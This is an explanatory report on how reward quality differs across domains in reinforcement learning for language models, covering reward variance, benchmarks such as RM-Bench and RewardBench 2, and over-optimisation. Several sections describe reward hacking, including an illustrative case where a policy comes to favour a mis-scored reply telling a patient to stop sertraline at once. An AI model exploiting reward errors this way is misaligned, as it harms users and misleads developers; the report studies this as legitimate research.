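# Uneven reward quality across domains and its effect on what language models learn

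## How models are trained on scores, and where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers a large collection of questions, a separate procedure scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more common. Developers use reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming, conversation, following instructions and declining dangerous requests. A computer can check the answers to some tasks, while for others the score is another model's estimate of what a person would have thought of the answer.

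### The policy and its update

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The starting text is the prompt, x, and the completed sequence of drawn tokens is the response, y. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy and is written π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Two responses drawn from the same prompt usually differ, and training depends on those differences.

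Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of web text, supplies most of its knowledge but does not make it an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known online as the RLHF Book, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops. Those later stages usually begin with instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning follows.

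A single update works roughly as follows. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, describes training steps that each sample 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 responses in all. Suppose one prompt asks for a program, and 4 of the 16 attempts work and score 1 while the other 12 score 0. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each response with the average for its own prompt, which here is 0.25, so the working programs score 0.75 above average and the broken ones 0.25 below. Up to a rescaling, those differences set the direction and size of the update. The tokens in the four working programs become slightly more probable and those in the other twelve slightly less probable. The next step then samples new responses from the updated model.

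The score normally covers the response as a whole. A program that works for a bad reason gets the same credit as one that works for a good reason, and if the scoring procedure mistakenly gives a response a high score, the update reinforces that response as much as it would a correct one.

### Scores learned from comparisons

For many requests, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to thousands of these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number, r.

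The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), so the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. With a 2-point lead, the prediction rises to 88%.

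Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The training program does this by minimising −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), summed over the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 point adds 0.31 to the total, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds 1.31, so mistakes have the most influence on how the model is adjusted.

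As Lambert points out, the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the general level of the fitted scores can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 3 for an essay therefore need not mean the same quality as a score of 3 for medical advice. The update described above uses differences within one prompt, which cancels the general level but not errors in the ranking.

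Raters' choices carry limited information. Lambert notes that the preferred response in a pair is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Raters also weigh several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and honesty, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* stresses that the reward model combines them all into a single number. The datasets are also small relative to what they have to represent. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Developers prefer on-policy pairs, which come from the model being trained or a close relative, because different models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on.

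That last point is also why RLHF does not simply maximise the score. Raters can cover only a sliver of what a policy might write, and elsewhere the reward model is extrapolating. A policy under strong pressure to score well can end up exactly where the extrapolation is too generous. So the objective subtracts a charge for drifting away from the starting model, π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

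The first term is the average reward over prompts and sampled responses. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It measures how much more likely training has made those responses. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, used β = 0.05 in most of its training runs. At that setting, a response that has become about 22,000 times more likely (a log ratio of 10) incurs a penalty of half a point of reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to gain reward. The penalty limits how far a faulty score can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the score.

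A reward model is also useful without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models this way with N = 16. Because the policy's weights never change, best-of-N shows which responses a reward model scores highly without the compute needed for training.

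### Three requests, three kinds of score

A model might be asked to write a C++ program that reads the distances between a set of towns and prints the length of the shortest route from the first to the last. A verifier compiles the program, runs it on inputs whose correct outputs the developer already knows, and compares the results, so no one has to judge the answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such an environment with 2,847 training problems from past programming olympiads, where a program scores 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise.

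Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues coined for their work on Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024. RLVR requires a known answer or a set of tests to check against, but the verifier can itself be a language model. The Nemotron 3.5 team, for example, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge answers to mathematics and science questions. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that the best practices for restraining drift in RLVR differ from those in RLHF.

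Verifiers also make errors. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests didn't cover, and a correct mathematical answer in an unexpected format can score zero. But these errors have a definite cause, and a developer can often fix them by adding a test or rewriting the code that compares the model's answer with the correct one.

A request such as *Argue in 600 words that cities should close their centres to cars* has no answer key. A reward model can compare two essays, but its scores will reflect what raters tended to choose, including for reasons that have little to do with the argument, such as length. A developer can instead prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the essays. This saves the cost of collecting preferences, but it doesn't establish whether the model's judgments are good.

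The third request is about a medicine: *I have taken sertraline for eight months and I feel well. Can I stop?* A good reply warns against stopping suddenly and sends the person to whoever prescribed the drug, but hundreds of differently worded replies could do that, so there is no single string to match. One solution is a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached, which an AI grader applies to the reply. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model assesses each criterion separately and a rule combines the results into one number. This makes it possible to score replies in domains without an answer key, but the score depends heavily on the grader. The score is wrong if the rubric omits a danger or the grader misreads the reply.

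An ordinary reward model could also score replies to the medicine question. The score would depend on which reply raters liked better, and a patient who wants to stop taking the medicine might well prefer the more permissive one. Developers choose the scoring method, and they combine methods. To train for good conversation, the Nemotron 3.5 team used a grader trained on human preferences, had it compare each response with a fixed response from another company's model, and averaged its scores on separate rubrics.

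### Many domains in one set of weights

In this report, a domain is a class of prompts that call for one kind of skill, such as coding or giving health advice. Users expect one model to handle every domain, and it uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes the model more likely to write working programs also slightly and unintentionally changes how it writes essays.

Training on one domain at a time can make a model worse at others, which gives developers a practical reason to train on the domains together. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that reinforcement learning on a single environment (a set of tasks with its own scoring procedure) led to severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 environments at once gave stable gains. Those environments covered areas including mathematics, code, puzzles, chat and safety. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025),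 the company had previously trained on different tasks in separate stages but abandoned that approach with the Nemotron 3 family.

In a mixed run, each response goes to the scorer for its own environment. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes one stage that combines RLVR and RLHF by sending some samples to verifiers and others to a reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) includes a simple example in which half the prompts are mathematics problems, scored by a rule-based verifier, and half are chat requests, scored by a reward model. All the scores are used to update the same policy. Unless the developer adds a correction, these updates don't account for how reliable each score is, so poor evidence about which advice is sound can influence the policy as much as excellent evidence about which programs work.

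Lambert describes a shift in 2026 towards training several specialist models and then merging them. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA branched off separate "teachers" for agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools), reasoning, vision and conversation. The final model, the student, then wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the teacher for each domain. This last step uses no verifier or reward model, but each teacher learned from one, so a flaw in a domain's scores can still reach the student through its teacher. Chat and vision improved more slowly than agentic and reasoning tasks, and NVIDIA added a second round aimed at chat and vision. Differences in reward quality are only one possible explanation for the slower progress.

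### A weak reward model and a weak reward system

Low reward model accuracy in a domain doesn't necessarily mean that training will go wrong there, because code can sometimes supply the score instead. One part of *RewardBench 2* tests precise instructions by adding a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to ordinary requests. The reward model sees four responses, only one of which obeys the constraint, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the comparison by Malik and colleagues, the reward model with the best overall average found the right response in 66.3% of cases, and several other strong ones did so in only about 40%. Yet a few lines of code can determine whether a response contains the letter u, and Malik and colleagues used such functions to build the test.

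A developer who trains with the function has a strong reward system for this domain, even though the reward model is weak. The reward system is everything that produces the score in a domain: reward models, verifiers, graders, rubrics, and the rules that decide which of them applies. The same is often true of code, since a reward model may be poor at telling a correct program from a subtly broken one while a good set of tests does it reliably. There is no such function for the question about sertraline, so any error by the reward model or the grader goes straight into training.

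The developer cares about true quality, such as whether the program works or the advice is sound. Reward quality is how closely the score tracks true quality among the responses the policy actually gives in a domain, and it can differ widely between domains in a single training run. How much do those differences determine which abilities improve? A common assumption is that rewards are good for code and poor for safety-relevant advice. Testing this assumption requires evidence about the whole reward system in each domain and about what models learned from those scores.

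## Why an accurate reward model can still teach little

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as people or another trusted judge. Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model that scores a good response at 0.501 and a bad one at 0.500 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them at 3 and −3. But the size of an update depends on the differences between scores, so the policy learns far more from the second reward model unless the algorithm rescales the scores.

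Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with proofs and experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measured the separation between scores by the reward variance, which is the square of the reward spread, the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses to the same prompt. The spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a policy writes nearly the same reply every time, almost any reward model will give those replies similar scores.

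### Three theorems about accuracy and spread

The first theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The same lower bound applies to raising true quality as well as the reward model's score. When all the likely responses have nearly equal scores, the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment to the weights) almost vanishes, and the proof shows that it cannot grow quickly.

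A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair correctly but gives all responses nearly the same score, so training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a single excellent response the top score and ranks almost every other pair wrongly. Training with it still raises true quality quickly, because probability moves straight to the excellent response. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. The theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work well and others badly.

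The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that already writes that answer fairly often will improve quickly. Another policy of equal average quality that almost never writes it will get the same low score on nearly every response, so it will learn almost nothing.

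None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. A best-of-N comparison, like the one Malik and colleagues ran on 113 reward models, therefore cannot show whether a reward model's scores are too close together for training.

### What happened in training

Human judgements are expensive, so Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth. They trained reward models on 80% of the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the rest for reinforcement learning. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model already trained to imitate example answers.

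They trained five reward models, which differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. For a sixth, they took ArmoRM's scores and divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This didn't change how it ranked the responses to any prompt, so its accuracy was 100%. They then put all the reward models on a common overall scale and trained the policy three times with each.

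On the policy's own responses, the five trained reward models had accuracies between 58.7% and 66.0% and variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth had a variance of only 0.11, and true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model raised true reward more than training directly on ArmoRM, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

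These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately extreme. When the experiment was repeated with the smaller Pythia-1B as the policy, the correlation between variance and true gain fell to 0.41. It fell to 0.26 when that policy had first learned from the same data as the reward models, which made the reward models' variances more alike. The experiments are good evidence that very low variance slows training, but weaker evidence that more variance is better in general. The sixth reward model resembles a mixed run in which one domain has compressed scores, because on half of the prompts it ranked responses perfectly but gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

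A second set of experiments used four public reward models and several starting policies. The table shows the gain in true reward after two epochs. "Instruct" marks policies that their developer had already tuned to follow instructions.

| Starting policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
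| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

For Pythia-2.8B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the most accurate of the four reward models, at 74.1% on the policy's own responses, but GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the opposite problem to compressed scores, with the highest variance for every starting policy but the lowest accuracy on their responses. With Llama-3.2-3B as the policy, RM-Gemma-2B's own score rose by 0.87, about twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's, but true reward rose by only 0.24.

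Several differences in the table, including those for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are no larger than the variation between runs. The gains also depend on the training algorithm. Training Llama-3.2-1B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) produced gains between 0.27 and 0.29 with all four reward models, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead.

### How correlation and spread combine

A short calculation shows how the two properties work together, and how they can produce skew, a change in a model's capability profile that comes from differences in reward between domains and not from the developer's intent. Start with a policy π₀ and make each response more or less likely according to its score r:

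π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(λr(x, y)) / Z(x)

The number λ sets the strength of this tilt, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. At λ = 0 the policy is unchanged. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) points out that the tilted policy is also the exact solution to the RLHF objective with its drift penalty. In the earlier notation for that penalty, λ = 1/β.

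Now let q be the true quality of a response, and let E₀ stand for an average over the starting policy's responses to one prompt. The average quality under the tilted policy is

Q(λ) = E₀[q · e^(λr)] / E₀[e^(λr)]

Differentiating this and setting λ = 0, where every exponential equals 1, gives

Q′(0) = E₀[qr] − E₀[q] · E₀[r] = Cov(r, q) = ρ · σ_r · σ_q

For a weak tilt, the gain in quality is about λ · ρ · σ_r · σ_q, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality, σ_r is the reward spread and σ_q is the spread of true quality. If all of a policy's responses are equally good, σ_q is zero and choosing among them cannot improve the policy, whatever the reward.

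The covariance also appears under other training rules. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses policies trained to imitate their own successful attempts. When an imperfect score defines success, the true objective improves by its covariance with the score, divided by the average score.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a policy trains on code and advice together, with the same λ for both:

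| Domain | Correlation | Reward spread | Quality spread | Initial gain | Initial gain after dividing by reward spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1.6λ | 0.8λ |
| Advice | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2λ | 0.2λ |

Code starts to improve eight times as fast as advice, although the developer may care about both equally. A factor of two comes from code's larger reward spread, which may be an accident of how the scorers assign points. Dividing each reward by its own spread cuts the ratio from eight to four. The remaining factor of four comes from the correlations, which rescaling cannot change. Multiplying the advice reward by four would equalise the initial gains, but that reward would still be mostly error, and the policy would learn four times as much from the error too.

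### Normalising rewards within a group

GRPO already subtracts the average reward for a prompt and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in that prompt's group of responses. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 programs worked, that standard deviation is 0.43, so the working programs get +1.73 and the broken ones get −0.58. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would give the same numbers.

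Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops the division and keeps only the subtraction. When responses have several rewards, *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. Removing the division did not improve results in its experiments. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) notes that subtracting and dividing do not change the shape of the reward distribution. A pass-or-fail reward still has only two possible values afterwards, and a reward with a few extreme values still has those extremes.

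When the differences between scores are mostly noise, normalising amplifies that noise. If a grader gives 16 equally good replies scores between 0.70 and 0.72, normalising turns those trivial differences into a full-size update. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying rewards by a constant amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and they report that doing so did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

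Verifiers can also produce a small spread of rewards. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time, about 0.1 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. If all 16 attempts in a group get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. According to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), some developers therefore leave out prompts with very high or very low pass rates, or sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

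Rubrics raise a related problem, because averaging many criteria tends to pull scores together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined rubric score, compared with 0.17 for the accuracy criteria and 0.20 for instruction following. But a smaller spread need not mean a smaller gain. Without normalisation, the covariance between quality and an average of several scores equals the average of each score's covariance with quality. Averaging can cancel errors as well as useful differences, so the combined score's correlation with quality may rise as its spread falls.

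### From pair accuracy to correlation

Benchmarks usually report accuracy on pairs, whereas the formula needs a correlation. The two are linked if score and quality follow a joint normal distribution. A relation that Richard Greiner published in 1909, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) restates, gives Kendall's τ as (2/π) · arcsin(ρ). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With no ties, it follows that

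pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, and a correlation of 0.2 to about 56%. Guessing gives 50%, so the advice reward in the example ranks pairs only slightly better than chance, but it still produces an initial gain a quarter as large as code's once both rewards have the same spread. An accuracy of 70% implies a correlation of 0.59, and 90% implies 0.95. These conversions are only rough for real rewards, which may not be normally distributed. A reward that is always 1 or 0, for example, is not. The accuracy also has to be measured on pairs of the policy's own responses.

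The results of Razin and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. Their most accurate trained reward model had an on-policy accuracy of 66.0%, which implies a correlation of about 0.48, and multiplying this by the model's spread of 0.79 gives 0.38. ArmoRM has a correlation of 1 with itself and a spread of 0.51, which gives 0.51. The formula therefore predicts that training directly on ArmoRM would start faster than training with any of the five reward models, but it started more slowly than with at least one of them. The formula correctly gives lower values to reward models with compressed scores, but it does not explain this result.

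When reward is negatively correlated with quality, training lowers quality. A reward model trained on the choices of patients who prefer permissive replies about sertraline could have a correlation of −0.2 with the quality of the advice. It would rank about 44% of pairs correctly, and the initial change in quality would be −0.2λ. The loss grows with the spread. If the spread were only 0.5, the loss would be 0.1λ, and normalising would double it. Average quality across domains can rise even as the advice gets worse. With equal numbers of code and advice prompts and no normalisation, the average would rise by 0.7λ.

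### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that each prompt has its own policy. In a real model, all domains share the same weights, so training on code can improve the model's advice even when the reward for advice is useless, or worsen it even when that reward is good.

Even when rewards are normalised, some domains can also change the shared weights more than others. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on four tasks: programming, competition mathematics, an arithmetic puzzle and questions about financial tables. They sampled the tasks equally and normalised the rewards. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradients from code were still up to 15 times those from mathematics, yet code was among the tasks whose training reward rose least. When the team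 instead trained more on tasks with larger gradients, that model's average accuracy across the four tasks fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. All four tasks have checkable answers, so the imbalance can't come from scoring some tasks with verifiers and others by human preferences.

The formula also does little to explain exploration, which is how a policy finds responses that it rarely writes at first. The tilt multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its score, however rare the response is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of gradient training, in which the push towards a response instead equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one, and training can stall on the mediocre one for a long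 time.

Some errors in the reward are therefore useful. In one of their simulations, an excellent response was worth 1, a mediocre response 0.8 and everything else −1. With the correct rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre response. When the reward wrongly gave that response −1, the policy moved directly to the excellent one. They found something similar with Qwen3-1.7B, which had to obey two formatting constraints at once. If the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both.

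Shang and colleagues also tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of RLHF, using 13 reward models and four starting policies. They compared ordinary accuracy with versions that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. The adjusted versions usually predicted better, but every correlation with the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and some were negative. They measured true reward with another reward model rather than direct human judgements.

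### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

The formula describes the start of training. Later, the rate of change of true quality is the covariance of r and q over the responses that the tilted policy π_λ now gives. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that once this covariance is zero or negative, the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Suppose that 60% of a policy's replies about sertraline are vague, 39% are careful, and 1% warmly tell the patient to stop taking it at once. The reward model scores these three kinds of reply 0, 1 and 3, but their true quality is 0, 1 and −1.

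| Strength of tilt, λ | Average score | Average true quality | Share of dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.99 | −0.15 | 54% |

At first, tilting mostly replaces vague replies with careful ones, and quality rises. As the tilt gets stronger, the rare reply with the mistaken score becomes the most likely one, and quality falls. A joint normal distribution would never produce this reversal, because tilting it shifts the averages but leaves the covariance unchanged. The conversion from accuracy to correlation therefore cannot be used to predict when a reward will fail under a strong tilt.

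Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, known as over-optimisation, in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point grew, true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of that divergence, then levelled off and declined. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has only one turning point as best-of-N selection becomes stronger.

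Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{K, log M})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Up to about K = log M, moving further can raise true quality. Beyond that point the data cannot support further gains, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They tested the relationship with M by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A square-root-of-log curve explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the best true reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

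The law implies that a domain with little preference data will peak earlier. The effect is modest: reducing M a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 3,000, lowers log M from 12.6 to 8.0, which cuts the useful KL divergence by about 37% and the attainable gain by about 20%. But the noise in these experiments was random, so more comparisons could average it out. If raters consistently prefer permissive medical advice, more of their comparisons will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, and they did not compare domains.

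How far each domain moves also affects whether a poorly scored domain declines first in a mixed run. For a weak tilt, the KL divergence is about λ²σ_r²/2. With the spreads from the earlier example, that is 2λ² for code and 0.5λ² for advice, so the advice reward's low spread partly protects against its errors. Normalising the rewards gives both domains a divergence of 0.5λ². If the developer then increases λ because code is still improving, advice moves as far as code and may already be past its peak.

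## Reward model accuracy measured domain by domain

The correlations in the example of code and advice were invented. To measure how accurate real reward models are, researchers need responses whose relative quality they already know. The benchmarks RM-Bench (October 2024) and RewardBench 2 (June 2025) supply such responses and report results by domain. In both, learned reward models were most accurate, or close to it, on safety and much weaker on mathematics. They were also much weaker on code in RM-Bench, while RewardBench 2 does not cover code. The common assumption about rewards would not predict this pattern.

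### RM-Bench: the same content in different styles

Earlier benchmarks often paired a good answer from a strong language model with a bad answer from a weak one. A reward model could do well on these pairs just by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a single model, GPT-4o, to write both responses wherever possible.

For the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o answered a factual question and then inserted an error into its answer. For example, one correct response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the incorrect version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics (529 prompts) and code (228), GPT-4o attempted each problem several times. The team kept one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem, checking mathematics against known answers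 and code with unit tests.

Some of the 441 safety prompts only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, the right response is a helpful answer and the wrong one is a refusal. The other prompts are harmful, so the right response is a refusal and the wrong one is a compliant answer from a model without safety training.

Guessing would pick the right response in 50% of pairs. GPT-4o also produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. Both responses have the same style in *normal* pairs. The right response is more elaborate than the wrong one in *easy* pairs and less elaborate in *hard* pairs.

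Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best overall average was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the Chinese company Skywork:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 |

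### What accuracy below chance means

Random guessing would score about 50% on the hard pairs. This reward model scored 28.4%, which means it preferred the wrong solution in 71.6% of them. It had learned to consistently favor elaborate answers, and on these pairs that preference outweighed its ability to detect mistakes.

A rough estimate of the effect of style is possible if the gap between two scores is treated as the sum of a bonus for being right, a bonus for a more elaborate style and normally distributed noise. Accuracy on normal pairs gives the size of the correctness bonus, and the difference in accuracy between easy and hard pairs gives the size of the style bonus. The style bonus is about twice as large as the correctness bonus in mathematics, about three and a half times as large in code, and less than a tenth as large on prompts that call for a refusal.

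The effect on training depends on what the policy writes. If its wrong answers are no more elaborate than its right ones, the style bonus favours neither, and the overall accuracy of 60.6% is a better guide than the hard score. The policy would slowly become more accurate, while its answers would quickly become longer and more heavily formatted. Once it wrote everything in the elaborate style, most pairs of its responses would be normal pairs, on which the reward model is 65.9% accurate.

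The danger is greatest where more elaborate answers are also more often wrong, for example if the policy pads its answers to problems it cannot solve. The covariance between score and quality can then be negative, in which case training makes the answers worse. Under the joint normal assumption, an accuracy of 28.4% corresponds to a correlation of −0.63, but that figure applies only to a policy whose pairs all resemble the hard ones.

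Not every reward model had this bias. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 67.4% on hard mathematics and 64.9% on easy mathematics, so style made little difference to its accuracy. The model with the highest score on hard code, 58.5%, scored only 48.7% on easy code. It rated plainer answers higher, which happened to help on the hard pairs.

The bias probably starts in the preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that raters chose the longer response in 56–63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data turned this mild tendency into a strong one. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on one of Skywork's public datasets and got 87.6% accuracy on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal pairs and 42.4% on hard pairs. Reweighting the training data raised the hard score to 56.6%, but the easy score fell by a similar amount. Accuracy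 also collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer, which they traced to a small class of training pairs.

### RewardBench 2: one right response among four

Most of RewardBench 2 uses the same format as its precise-instructions test, with one right response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which makes it less likely that reward models had already seen them in training. They built each domain differently:

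| Domain | Items | Right response | Wrong responses | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Break the constraint | Small programs, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct | Incorrect | Majority vote among models, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part | Comply | GPT-4o with rubrics, then by hand |
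| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Answer a slightly different question | Checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect | By hand |

The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would teach the policy to say "red" even though both answers are correct.

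The next table includes three learned reward models and three language models acting as judges. The judges are LMUnit, from Contextual AI, and two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which received the prompt and responses and gave written verdicts.

| Scorer | Safety | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Ties | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 |
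| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 89.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 |

The leading reward model scored 19 points higher on safety than on mathematics. Of the 21 scorers for which Malik and colleagues list results, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on mathematics than on safety. They note that companies' content filters may have blocked some safety requests, so Gemini's safety score may be slightly too low.

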